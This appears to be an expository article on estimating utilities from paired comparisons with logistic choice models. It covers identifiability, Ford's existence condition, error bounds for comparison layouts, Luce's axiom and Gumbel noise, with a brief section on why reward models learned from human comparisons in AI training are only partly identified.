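# Inferring preferences from binary choices with logistic models: what the data can and cannot identify

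## The logistic choice model and what identifiability means

Inferring preferences from binary choices means estimating how much a person values each option in a set from a record of which one they picked from each pair they were offered. Psychologists, sports statisticians, economists and AI developers all do this, and most start from the same model. It assumes that the person attaches a hidden number to each option and picks the option with the larger number more often, though not always. Fitting the model is routine, but very different sets of hidden numbers can produce exactly the same pattern of choices, and when they do, no amount of further data will make it possible to distinguish them.

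### The model

Suppose one user repeatedly sees the same few pairs of options. The user's *utility function*, u, gives each option a hidden number, so u(a) is the utility of option a. Each recorded pick is a *binary choice*. People sometimes answer differently when they see the same pair twice, so the analyst treats each pick as a *Bernoulli variable*, a coin flip with its own probability of heads. *From Weights to Words* (2026), a paper on predicting human judgments on topics such as moral dilemmas, models an annotator's label this way. The label is 1 if the annotator prefers the first of two actions and 0 if not, and the probability of a 1 depends on the difference between the two utilities.

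A difference in utility can be any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The curve that converts one into the other is the *link function*, and the usual choice is the logistic link,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)),

which gives

P(a over b) = σ(β(u(a) - u(b))).

When two options have equal utilities, the user is equally likely to pick either. As the gap in utility widens, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1 but never reaches it. The multiplier β is the *choice precision*. At β = 0 the user picks at random whatever the options are, and at very high β the user almost always picks the better one. Setting β = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Other S-shaped curves would also work, and the arguments for preferring the logistic curve came later.

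The logistic link is easy to invert. If p is the probability of picking a over b, the odds are p/(1 - p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under the logistic link, the log-odds equal β(u(a) - u(b)), so anyone who knows p and β can find the utility difference by dividing the log-odds by β.

In practice the analyst has picks and no probabilities. Let y_i be 1 if the user picked a_i over b_i on occasion i, and 0 if the user picked b_i. The *log-likelihood* of a candidate utility function is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the whole record:

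ℓ(u) = Σ_i [ y_i log σ(β(u(a_i) - u(b_i))) + (1 - y_i) log σ(β(u(b_i) - u(a_i))) ].

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the u that makes this sum largest. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this is ordinary logistic regression in which each occasion contributes a row with +1 for one option, -1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. Summing over occasions assumes that the picks are independent and that whoever chose the pairs did so without regard to the utilities. Real comparison records can violate the second assumption, as when a tournament pairs winners with winners.

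### Options A, B and C

Give the user three options with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and set β = 1.

| Pair | Utility difference | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.731 | 2.72 | 1 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.731 | 2.72 | 1 |
| C over A | 2 | 0.881 | 7.39 | 2 |

Suppose an analyst knows only the probabilities, not the utilities. A probability of 0.731 gives odds of 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, whose logarithm is 1, so B is one unit above A. The same calculation puts C one unit above B. The third row is then redundant because C must be two units above A, and the analyst could predict the 0.881 without ever seeing C against A.

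This redundancy also means that the model can fail. Suppose the user picked C over A only 60% of the time, with the other two probabilities unchanged. The log-odds no longer add up, so no three utilities can reproduce the pattern, and the model is *misspecified*. It can still be fitted, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry fit then gives the choice probabilities closest to the true ones that the model can express. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions), averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit in this example gives 0.614 for B over A, 0.614 for C over B and 0.717 for C over A, which is wrong on all three pairs. An analyst who showed C against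 A more often would estimate different utilities for the same user. The model has more room to fail in this way as the number of options grows. Fang and colleagues count n(n - 1)/2 pairwise probabilities for n options but only n - 1 free numbers in the model, so with 100 options the model has 99 numbers to match 4,950 probabilities.

Utilities of 10, 11 and 12 fit the well-behaved user's choices exactly as well as the original utilities. The differences are still 1, 1 and 2, so the probabilities are still 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. The log-likelihood is also the same for every record the user could produce, because u enters the formula only through differences. Utilities of 0, 2 and 4 fit equally well if β is 0.5, and no number of choices would favour any of these descriptions over the others.

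### Identification, existence and precision

An analyst who gets a strange utility estimate may have run into any of three quite separate problems, and the cures differ.

Utilities are *identified* if knowing the true choice probabilities exactly would be enough to determine them. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, explicitly separated this question for economists from the limits of finite samples. He assumed the statistician knew the full probability distribution behind the observations and asked what would remain unknown. In his example, a market's demand and supply lines both shift, and the statistician sees only the prices and quantities where they cross. A prankster who knows both equations adds two-thirds of one to a third of the other and presents the result as the demand equation. As long as its slope has the right sign, the fake equation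 has the proper form and fits every observation, however many there are. The constant in the A, B, C example is undetectable in the same way. With β = 1, the probabilities identify the differences between the utilities but not their level.

*Existence* means that the sample yields a finite estimate. If the user chooses between A and B ten times, B wins all ten with probability 0.731^10, a little over 4%. The log-likelihood is then 10 log σ(d), where d is the utility difference. This keeps rising as d grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. For C against A, the chance of ten straight wins is 28%. The true differences are still identified as exactly 1 and 2, and a longer record would almost certainly include a loss for the preferred option, which would make the estimate finite. With many options, the exact condition for a finite estimate dates from 1957 and depends on which options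 beat which across the whole record.

*Precision* is how close an estimate from a finite sample is likely to be to the true value. If B wins seven of the ten picks, the estimated difference is log(7/3), or 0.85. Its standard error is roughly 1/√(np(1 - p)), or 0.69, where n is the number of picks and p is the observed share. A 95% interval runs from about -0.5 to 2.2, so the analyst cannot be confident that the user prefers B. With 1,000 picks, of which 731 go to B, the interval narrows to between 0.86 and 1.14.

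More data makes estimates more precise and usually ensures that finite estimates exist, but it does not fix a failure of identification. Software can hide this failure. Many fitting routines add a small penalty on large utilities, which guarantees finite estimates for any record. The penalty also centres the estimates on zero, so the A, B, C user's utilities come out near -1, 0 and 1. The zero in the middle comes entirely from the penalty.

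### Equivalence, invariance and normalisation

Two utility functions are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same choice probabilities for every pair on offer, as (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) do. An *invariance* is a change to the utilities that keeps all these probabilities the same, such as adding a constant to every utility. Listing the invariances of a kind of data compactly states everything the data cannot determine about the utilities.

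*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) lists more than two dozen uses of the word "identification" in econometrics. Lewbel calls a quantity *point identified* when no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. It is *partially identified*, or set identified, when the knowable facts exclude some values but leave more than one, and the remaining values form the identified set. The same problem can contain quantities of both kinds. In the example with β = 1, the difference u(B) - u(A) is point identified if the user has compared A and B, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. The utility function as a whole is only partially identified, and its identified set consists of all triples of the form (c, 1 + c, 2 + c).

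An identified set can also be an interval. Suppose that in an infinite sequence of choices between A and B, 70% of the entries record B, 20% record A, and 10% are missing for unknown reasons. The true probability of choosing B over A could then be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, and the utility difference anywhere from 0.85 to 1.39. Collecting more records with the same pattern of missing entries would not narrow that range.

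A *normalisation* is a convention that picks one function from a set of equivalent ones. Common normalisations for the Bradley-Terry model set one option's utility to zero or make the utilities sum to zero. When β is unknown, the scale of the utilities also needs a convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which concerns fitting language models to individual users, describes each user by non-negative weights on several rewards and a choice temperature, the inverse of β. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves every choice probability unchanged. If the weights are required to sum to one, the data can determine the weights and the temperature separately, provided the comparisons vary enough across the rewards.

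Lewbel calls a normalisation "free" only if it does not affect the quantities the analyst cares about, so whether it is free depends on the use. Economists often give the "outside option" of buying nothing a utility of zero. For a single decision this is free, as long as one reads every other utility as relative to that of buying nothing. In a model of decisions over many periods, setting the utility of buying nothing to zero in every period assumes that this utility is the same this year as next, which is a substantive claim about the person and could be false.

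### When an ambiguity does harm

Ambiguity about a utility function matters only when two functions that fit the data equally well would lead to different decisions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test. Let f(u) be the data that a utility function u would generate in unlimited quantity, and g(u) the decision that someone would make based on u. The data suffice for the decision if f(u) = f(u') always implies g(u) = g(u'), meaning that any change to u that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the decision unchanged.

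C is the user's best option whether the utilities of A, B and C are (0, 1, 2) or (10, 11, 12). Under both functions, B for certain also has the same expected utility as a fair coin flip between A and C (1 against 1, or 11 against 11). But a shopkeeper who stocks only options with a utility above 5 will stock none of them under the first function and all three under the second. Adding "nothing" as an option and letting the user choose between it and the others solves this problem by turning the missing level into a difference. Similarly, with the leaky log, the analyst can be certain that the user prefers B to A but cannot know whether the gap exceeds one unit.

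AI developers face this problem because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers from a language model than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons, fit a utility function to them, called a *reward function*, r, and train the model to produce answers that score highly on it. The comparisons identify only differences in reward, and the fitted function then guides the model's answers in situations that no annotator judged. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that a machine that learns what a person wants by watching them choose can never fully recover the person's utility, because preferences alone do not identify it.

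An unknown constant is a mild case of this. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a worse one, in which annotators do not always attend closely to both answers and may lean towards one of them by default. The log-odds of 2 for C over A could then come from a utility advantage of 2 for C with no default leaning, or from a utility disadvantage of 1 combined with a default leaning of 3 towards C. The paper proves that any reward function can fit the choices in this way, given suitable defaults, and that neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind will show which one is right. The two explanations rank A and C in opposite orders, so a developer who trains on the wrong one will push the model towards the answer that people would reject if they looked at both properly.

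## From 1927: utilities for a fixed list of options

The oldest version of the problem has a fixed list of options and one unknown number for each. A psychologist, a mathematician and a pair of statisticians each found a way to estimate those numbers from paired comparisons. The mathematician's method was the same as the statisticians'.

### Thurstone, Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained why people give inconsistent answers to the same pair. He supposed that their impression of an option's quality, such as that of a handwriting specimen, varies from one look to the next, and that they pick whichever option makes the better impression at that moment. He spaced his scale so that the impressions of any one option follow a normal distribution, and he placed the option at its most common impression. In the simplest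 of his five cases, impressions of all options vary equally and independently. The gap between two options is then √2 times the normal quantile of the share of judgments that favour the better one. If B beats A 73.1% of the time, the quantile is 0.616 and the gap is 0.87 standard deviations of one option's impressions. In modern terms, Thurstone's link function is the cumulative normal curve.

Thurstone also checked whether the data could determine all his unknowns. His most general case gives every pair its own correlation between the two impressions, and he called it insoluble because each new pair adds an unknown. If the whole list shares one correlation, m options have 2m - 1 unknowns, once one option sets the zero and unit of the scale, and m(m - 1)/2 observed proportions. Four options give six proportions for seven unknowns and five give ten for nine, so he set the minimum at five.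 Such a count can show that a model has too many unknowns, but it can't prove that the equations are sufficient, since some may be redundant.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone applied the method to crime. He had 266 students at the University of Chicago compare all 171 pairs of 19 offences and underline the more serious one in each. He converted each proportion into a normal quantile and summed the quantiles for each offence. The sums give only relative positions, so he set the zero at vagrancy, which came out as the least serious. Once he had also estimated a separate error for each offence, the scale predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Other predictions missed by as much as 9 percentage points. The scale placed rape above homicide because of how the two compared with the other offences, even though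 56% of the students had judged homicide worse than rape. Thurstone admitted that having to treat 266 people's opinions as scatter around a single common value was a weak point.

Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. His paper, which bibliographies date to 1928 or 1929, gives each player a positive strength π and sets the probability that i beats j at π_i/(π_i + π_j). If strength is the exponential of utility, π = e^u, this is the logistic model with β = 1. Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928* (2013), observes that Zermelo simply asserted the formula. Zermelo estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, which was still new, and used the New York tournament of 1924 as his worked example.

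Hardly any statisticians noticed Zermelo's paper. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, date its rediscovery to the mid-1960s. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same model and nearly the same algorithm for comparing experimental treatments, apparently without knowing of Zermelo. They also observed, in a passage quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), that differences between treatments should be read from the logarithms of the strengths (the utilities), which lie on a linear scale.

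### Which differences the probabilities determine

Choice probabilities leave the level of the utilities open, as the A, B, C example showed. Whether anything else is undetermined depends on which pairs the user has compared. Suppose that two utility functions, u and v, both give the true probabilities for every compared pair. The logistic curve is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities imply equal differences:

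u(a) - u(b) = v(a) - v(b), and therefore u(a) - v(a) = u(b) - v(b).

The *comparison graph* has a point for each option and a line between any two options that the user has compared. The second equation means that u - v has the same value at both ends of every line. If the graph is connected, so that a chain of lines leads from any option to any other, u and v differ only by a constant. The analyst can then recover the utility difference between any two options by adding up the log-odds along a chain between them. This requires probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, since a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds, and it assumes that logistic utilities exist.

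If the graph of comparisons falls into separate pieces, adding a constant to every utility in one piece doesn't change the fit. Suppose a user compares A with B and C with D, but never compares an option from the first pair with one from the second. B beats A 73.1% of the time and D beats C 88.1% of the time. Utilities of (0, 1, 5, 7) for A, B, C and D fit these probabilities perfectly, and so do (0, 1, -5, -3). D is the best option under the first set and B under the second. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes the same point with strengths, where doubling every strength in one group leaves the likelihood unchanged.

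A fitting routine with a small penalty on large utilities would centre each pair on zero and give A, B, C and D utilities of roughly -0.5, 0.5, -1 and 1. These values rank all four options, with D first and C last, even though no choice supports any of the orderings between groups. Comparing one cross-group pair, such as B and C, would remove the second constant.

Connectedness is enough only because the logistic model lets the analyst add up differences. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) contrasts this with weaker models, including "noisy sorting", in which the better option in any pair wins with the same probability however far apart the two are. If the user compares every option only with a single reference option, the win rates place all the options on one scale under the logistic model. The same comparisons under noisy sorting show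 only whether each option is better or worse than the reference. Two options on the same side of the reference have the same win rate, so even unlimited data would leave their order unknown.

### The estimating equation and Zermelo's iteration

Let w_ij be the number of times i beat j and n_ij the number of times the user compared them. With β = 1 and p_ij = σ(u_i - u_j), grouping the picks by pair turns the log-likelihood into

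ℓ(u) = Σ w_ij log σ(u_i - u_j), summed over all ordered pairs.

The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 - σ(z). Raising u_i makes i's recorded wins more probable and its recorded losses less probable, so

∂ℓ/∂u_i = Σ_j w_ij(1 - p_ij) - Σ_j w_ji p_ij = Σ_j w_ij - Σ_j n_ij p_ij.

This is zero for every option at the maximum. The first sum is i's total number of wins, W_i, and the second is i's expected number of wins under the model. The best-fitting utilities are therefore the ones that make every option's expected wins equal its observed wins.

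The equation has no closed-form solution in general. Zermelo wrote the probability as π_i/(π_i + π_j), took π_i outside the sum, and rearranged:

π_i = W_i / Σ_j [ n_ij / (π_i + π_j) ].

He started with arbitrary positive strengths, put them into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeated. The likelihood rises at every step, and the iteration converges to the maximum from any starting point if a finite maximum exists (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*).

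In an example with three options and ten comparisons per pair, B beats A 7 times, C beats B 7 times and C beats A 8 times, so A has 5 wins, B has 10 and C has 15. If every strength starts at 1, each denominator is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, and the new strengths are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The overall scale of the strengths is arbitrary because it corresponds to the free constant in the utilities, so we can divide every strength by B's after each round to keep B at 1.

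| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 1 | 1.778 |
| 3 | 0.461 | 1 | 1.944 |
| 6 | 0.468 | 1 | 2.104 |
| Limit | 0.469 | 1 | 2.130 |

The logarithms of the final strengths are -0.756, 0 and 0.756. With these utilities, the expected number of wins is 6.8 for B over A, 6.8 for C over B and 8.2 for C over A. C's expected wins total 6.8 + 8.2 = 15, which satisfies the equation.

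The individual results affect the estimated utilities only through each option's total wins. Suppose instead that B had beaten A all 10 times, C had beaten B all 10 times, and C and A had split their comparisons 5-5. The totals would again be 5, 10 and 15, so the estimated utilities would be the same. The logistic model fits these results badly, but to see this from the data, an analyst has to compare expected and observed wins for each pair, as Thurstone did with his offences, because the estimates alone don't show it.

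In the example, the remaining error in C's strength roughly halves with each round, which would be slow for a long list. Mark Newman proposed a different rearrangement of the same equation, which reaches 0.471 for A and 2.133 for C after three rounds on this record. Zermelo's version reaches only 0.461 and 1.944 in the same number of rounds. Han and colleagues show that Newman's version can fail to converge if the analyst computes all the new strengths at once from the old ones, but that updating them one at a time, using each new value immediately, avoids the problem.

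### Undefeated options and Ford's condition

Now suppose C wins all 20 of its comparisons, while B still beats A 7 times out of 10. C's expected wins must equal 20, but every winning probability is below 1, so no finite utility satisfies the equation. In Zermelo's iteration, C's strength relative to B is 2.86, 4.86, 6.98 and 9.10 after the first four rounds, and it keeps rising by about 2.1 per round. C's utility is about 5.4 above B's after 100 rounds and 7.7 above after 1,000. A program that stops once the changes become small therefore reports a value that depends on when it stops. The gap between A and B settles at 0.85, the value given by their ten comparisons alone.

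In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for avoiding this. For every split of the options into two non-empty groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give an equivalent condition, that a chain of wins must lead from every option i to every other option j. In such a chain, i beat some option, that option beat another, and so on down to j.

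To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that one group has never beaten anything outside it. Lowering all the utilities in that group by the same amount does not change the probabilities within each group, and it makes any recorded losses to outsiders more probable. The likelihood therefore never falls, so it has no unique finite maximum. The condition is also sufficient. When it holds and the differences between utilities grow without limit, some group of options falls infinitely far below the rest, yet a member of that group has beaten an outsider. The probability of that recorded win goes to zero and the log-likelihood goes to minus infinity, so the maximum must lie at finite utilities. The maximum is unique up to the added constant because, on a connected graph, the log-likelihood is strictly concave in every direction that changes a difference between utilities.

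Ford's condition is stricter than connectedness because it depends on which options won. A graph is connected if, however the options are split into two groups, at least one comparison crosses the split. Ford's condition also requires a win in each direction, which takes at least two comparisons. If the user has compared the options only in a chain, each with the next, then each option in a neighbouring pair must have beaten the other at least once. C has no finite estimate because it is undefeated, even though the graph is fully connected.

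Zermelo had gone further than Ford. According to Glickman, Zermelo showed how to divide any tournament into irreducible groups, each of which either satisfies the condition internally or contains a single player. When one group dominates another, the ratio of the weaker group's strengths to the stronger group's goes to zero. In the example, the groups are {A, B} and {C}, and the estimate of 0.85 within {A, B} is still usable.

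An analyst who wants a finite estimate for C has to use information from outside the data. One way is to cap the size of the utilities, which makes C's estimate equal to the cap. Glickman describes a Bayesian alternative, which starts with a prior distribution over strengths and updates it using the results. This always gives an estimate, but the prior determines how far above B the undefeated C ends up.

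### How the layout of comparisons governs error

Researchers can check Ford's condition only after they have the results. Bong and Rinaldo give a test to use beforehand, based on the *Laplacian* of the comparison graph. For any pattern of errors in the estimated utilities, this matrix gives the squared error in the utility difference between compared options, averaged over the scheduled comparisons. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the lowest possible average when the errors sum to zero and their squares sum to 1. If λ₂ is small, some large pattern of errors barely affects the compared differences. λ₂ is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

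Bong and Rinaldo weight each compared pair by p(1 - p), because near-certain results carry little information. For m options and N total comparisons, they prove that Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√m if the weighted λ₂ is at least 2 log(m)/N. With 100 options and one comparison per pair, λ₂ is large enough whenever the best and worst utilities are within about 2.2 of each other. The guarantee is loose, because it allows a 20% chance of failure even when all utilities are equal, where a given option has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of winning all 99 of its comparisons.

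A finite estimate can still be inaccurate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, bound the worst-case error of the best possible estimator when utilities lie within a known range. The squared error, summed over all m options, is at most of order m/(λ₂N), where λ₂ comes from the unweighted Laplacian. No layout can achieve a better rate than m²/N. Comparing every pair equally often achieves this rate, and so does a star, in which every other option is compared only with one central option. At that rate, a list twice as long needs twice as many comparisons to keep the same average squared error per option.

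The table applies this to 100 options and 10,000 comparisons. Each standard error is for the utility difference that the layout estimates least precisely, and comes from the usual large-sample formula for options of nearly equal utility.

| Layout | Comparisons per compared pair | Standard error | Order of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2 | 0.20 | m²/N |
| Star | 101 | 0.28 | m²/N |
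| Two groups of 50, one pair across | 4 | 1.0 | between m³/N and m⁴/N |
| Chain | 101 | 2.0 | between m³/N and m⁴/N |

In the chain, the difference between the two end options is the sum of 99 estimated gaps, and their errors accumulate. In the star, any difference between two outer options involves only two gaps. The layout with two groups measures differences within each group well, but the comparison between groups depends on about four picks. If the two bridging options are equally good, all four picks go the same way one time in eight, and the estimated gap between the groups is then infinite.

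In simulations with five layouts, Shah and colleagues found the largest errors for the chain and for two groups joined by a single pair, as the theory predicts. They also show that the m²/N rate can be achieved without comparing every pair. It holds for an *expander*, in which each option is compared with only a fixed number of others, but the pairs are spread so that no large group is weakly connected to the rest. With ten partners per option, a list of 100 needs only 500 distinct pairs instead of 4,950. Asking people for numerical ratings instead of picks would change the constants in these results but not the rates. Pukdee and colleagues have since defined a measure of connectivity for learned functions that reduces to λ₂ when the options form a fixed list.

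The bounds from Shah and colleagues can be very pessimistic because they treat the layout and the spread of utilities separately. If utilities run from -B to B, their bound contains a factor of e^(4B), which is about 3,000 when B is 2. Bong and Rinaldo consider evenly spaced options, each compared only with those within W places of it in the ranking. This excludes lopsided pairs, and the factor falls to e^(4BW/m), where m is the number of options. When B is 2 and W is a tenth of m, the factor is about 2.2.

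A narrow band also has a drawback, because it makes the graph more like a chain. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the Bong and Rinaldo bound is smallest when the band covers roughly one unit of utility, a gap at which the better option wins 73% of the time. Setting up such a schedule requires knowing the approximate ranking in advance. Bong and Rinaldo suggest that an online system could choose each new pair using its latest estimates, but their theorems assume a schedule fixed before any results arrive.

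## From 1958: what the logistic form adds to a ranking

A user who always picks the better option reveals only an order. If C always beats B and B always beats A, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 fit the choices as well as 0, 1 and 1,000 do, because each pick depends only on which number is larger. Inconsistent choices also provide evidence about the size of the differences. Someone who picks B over A 73% of the time and C over B 99% of the time seems to care more about the second difference, or at least finds it easier to act on. Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation on this idea in the nineteenth century. From 1958, economists and mathematical psychologists worked out what must be true of choice probabilities for the idea to work, and what further assumptions the logistic curve requires.

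### Debreu's quadruple condition

Write P(a,b) for the probability that the user picks a over b. Gerard Debreu, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), looked for conditions under which comparing two choice probabilities amounts to comparing two utility differences:

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) - u(b) ≥ u(c) - u(d).

Moving terms across the second inequality gives u(a) - u(c) ≥ u(b) - u(d). Any utility function of this kind therefore forces a pattern on the probabilities:

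if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

This is the *quadruple condition*. It contains no utilities, so an analyst who knows the probabilities can check it directly. Debreu proved that the condition is also sufficient when the set of options has no gaps. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) take this to mean that if one option beats option *a* with probability at least *q* and another does so with probability at most *q*, then some option beats *a* with probability exactly *q*. They also require that P(x,z) vary continuously with P(x,y) and P(y,z), and that no probability be 0 or 1. The utility function is then unique except for its zero and its unit. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) describes the resulting model as one in which the choice probability strictly increases with the utility difference.

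The measurement requires a set of options with no gaps in utility. Suppose there are only three options, and the user picks B over A 65% of the time, C over B 80% and C over A 88%. Set u(A) to 0 and u(C) to 1. The difference in utility between B and C must be larger than the difference between A and B, so u(B) lies between 0 and 0.5, and the order of the probabilities doesn't narrow the range further. With a richer set, the analyst can look for an option M that C beats exactly as often as M beats A. Davidson and Marschak call M a *stochastic midpoint*, and its utility has to be 0.5. The midpoint of A and M has utility 0.25, and further halving locates B as precisely as the analyst likes. The analyst never has to assume a shape for the link function. Methods for estimating utilities from real samples without that assumption date from 1975.

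The method fails when people always make the same choice. An old rule in psychophysics is that differences noticed equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". Davidson and Marschak point out that people always pick six cents over five cents and $5,000 over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so without the exception the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000.

Davidson and Marschak also tested a consequence of the quadruple condition called *strong transitivity*. If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then P(a,c) must be at least as large as the larger of them. They gave 17 Stanford students 319 choices, nearly all between pairs of even-chance money wagers. In a pilot study, students who saw the same pair again almost always repeated their earlier choice, apparently from memory, which would have made nearly every estimated probability 0 or 1. In the main experiment,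 the researchers therefore never repeated a pair and instead counted cycles, in which a student picked a over b, b over c and c over a. Random picks would produce 19 cycles in 76 triples on average, and the students averaged 10.4. Davidson and Marschak had calculated 10.45 for strongly transitive choosers, but only by assuming that the true probabilities are spread evenly over every strongly transitive combination, so the close match only weakly supports the condition. The experiment also did not measure any single pair's choice probability.

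### Luce's axiom and the product rule

Debreu's condition is compatible with any increasing curve. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that leaves only the logistic one. It requires that removing options from a menu of any size only rescales the probabilities of the remaining options so that they sum to one. If the user with utilities 0, 1 and 2 chooses from all three options at once, the probabilities are 9.0% for A, 24.5% for B and 66.5% for C. Removing C leaves the ratio of B to A at 2.72, so B beats A 73.1% of the time, as in the original paired comparison.

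Luce proved that the axiom holds exactly when each option can be given a positive number v so that its probability of being chosen is v divided by the sum of the v's on the menu. The v's are Zermelo's strengths, and their logarithms are the utilities of the logistic model with β = 1. The unit and zero of Debreu's utilities are both arbitrary, but the logistic form fixes the unit by measuring utility differences in log-odds.

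For a pair, the odds of a over b are v_a/v_b. Multiplying the odds around a triangle cancels everything:

(v_a/v_b)(v_b/v_c)(v_c/v_a) = 1.

Each of these odds is also a ratio of choice probabilities, such as P(a,b)/P(b,a). Substituting those ratios and clearing the denominators gives the *product rule*:

P(a,b)P(b,c)P(c,a) = P(b,a)P(c,b)P(a,c).

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes the rule in terms of cycles. If a user chooses independently from each pair of three options, a cycle in one direction is as likely as a cycle in the other. The rule is also sufficient for the logistic model if no probability is 0 or 1. If u(a) is the log-odds of a over any fixed reference option r, applying the rule to a, b and r shows that the log-odds of a over b equal u(a) - u(b), which is the logistic model. An analyst who knows all the pairwise probabilities therefore needs to check only this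 rule.

Suppose a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time. The odds are 7/3 in each case, so under the logistic model the odds of a over c must be 49/9, a probability of 49/58 or 84.5%. If a beats c only 70% of the time, the two sides of the product rule are 0.147 and 0.063, and no logistic utility function exists. No other increasing curve would fit either, because equal probabilities would require u(a) - u(b), u(b) - u(c) and their sum to be equal. They would then all be zero, which would make every probability 50%. If a beat c 80% of the time, the logistic curve would still be ruled out, but other increasing curves would remain possible.

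The next table gives the probability that a beats c under three curves. The Laplace curve comes from a threshold model of choice that Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969.

| Curve | If a beats b and b beats c 70% of the time | If both are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Logistic | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 85.3% | 99.5% |

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that all three fit Dawkins's own paired comparisons very well. This is unsurprising, because separating the logistic from the normal prediction in the 70% case would take about 8,000 picks between a and c, even with the other two probabilities known exactly. A good logistic fit is therefore poor evidence that the curve is logistic rather than something similar. Large departures from the logistic form are easier to detect. With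 observed shares of 70% on all three pairs, the log-odds fail to add up by 0.85. The standard error is 1.20 with ten picks per pair, which is too large to establish a failure, and 0.38 with 100.

### Gumbel noise

Luce's axiom restricts choices but doesn't explain how the user makes them. In Thurstone's mechanism, the user compares noisy impressions of the options, but his normally distributed noise doesn't produce a logistic curve. If the noise follows a *Gumbel distribution* instead, the curve is exactly logistic.

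Let the user's impression of option a be u(a) + X_a, where the noise terms are independent and each falls below x with probability exp(-e^(-x)). The user picks the option with the larger impression. Write d for u(a) - u(b). If a's noise happens to equal x, then a wins whenever b's noise is below x + d, which has probability exp(-e^(-(x + d))). Averaging over x, whose density is e^(-x) exp(-e^(-x)), gives

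P(a,b) = ∫ e^(-x) exp(-e^(-x)(1 + e^(-d))) dx.

The substitution t = e^(-x) turns this into the integral of e^(-t(1 + e^(-d))) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(-d)), or σ(d). With more than two options, the same steps give Luce's formula. Scaling the noise by 1/β changes the log-odds to βd, so the choice precision β is the inverse of the noise's spread.

Economists usually cite Daniel McFadden's 1974 paper on conditional logit for this derivation, but Yellott credits the result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley, whose proof Luce had already cited in 1965. McFadden also proved the converse, that under a technical condition no other independent and identically distributed noise satisfies Luce's axiom on menus of every size.

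Gumbel noise looks arbitrary, and Yellott looked for a reason to prefer it. He imagined someone choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then from k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. The chance of choosing coffee should arguably be the same both times. Yellott proved that, among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The largest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by log k, so the highest perceived value for each drink rises by the same amount. If the noise had a fixed maximum, the largest noise draw for every drink would approach that maximum as k grew, and the chance of choosing the person's favourite would approach 1.

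The argument is less attractive when only one drink is duplicated. Someone who likes all three drinks equally picks coffee a third of the time. Under Luce's formula, adding a second identical cup of coffee raises that to half, because the model treats the person's impressions of the two cups as independent.

### What choices among three options add

Choices between pairs depend on the noise only through the difference X_b - X_a, and different distributions can have the same difference. The simplest example is Gumbel noise with its sign reversed. Pairwise choices are still logistic with the same utilities, but choices from the full menu change:

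| Noise | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Reversed Gumbel | 5.3% | 24.5% | 70.2% |

Reversed noise can arise naturally. A user with Gumbel impressions who names the *worst* option by picking the lowest impression is in effect choosing the best under reversed noise. Luce found in 1959 that his axiom can't hold for both choosing the best and choosing the worst if the user bases both answers on the same impressions, unless all options are equally good.

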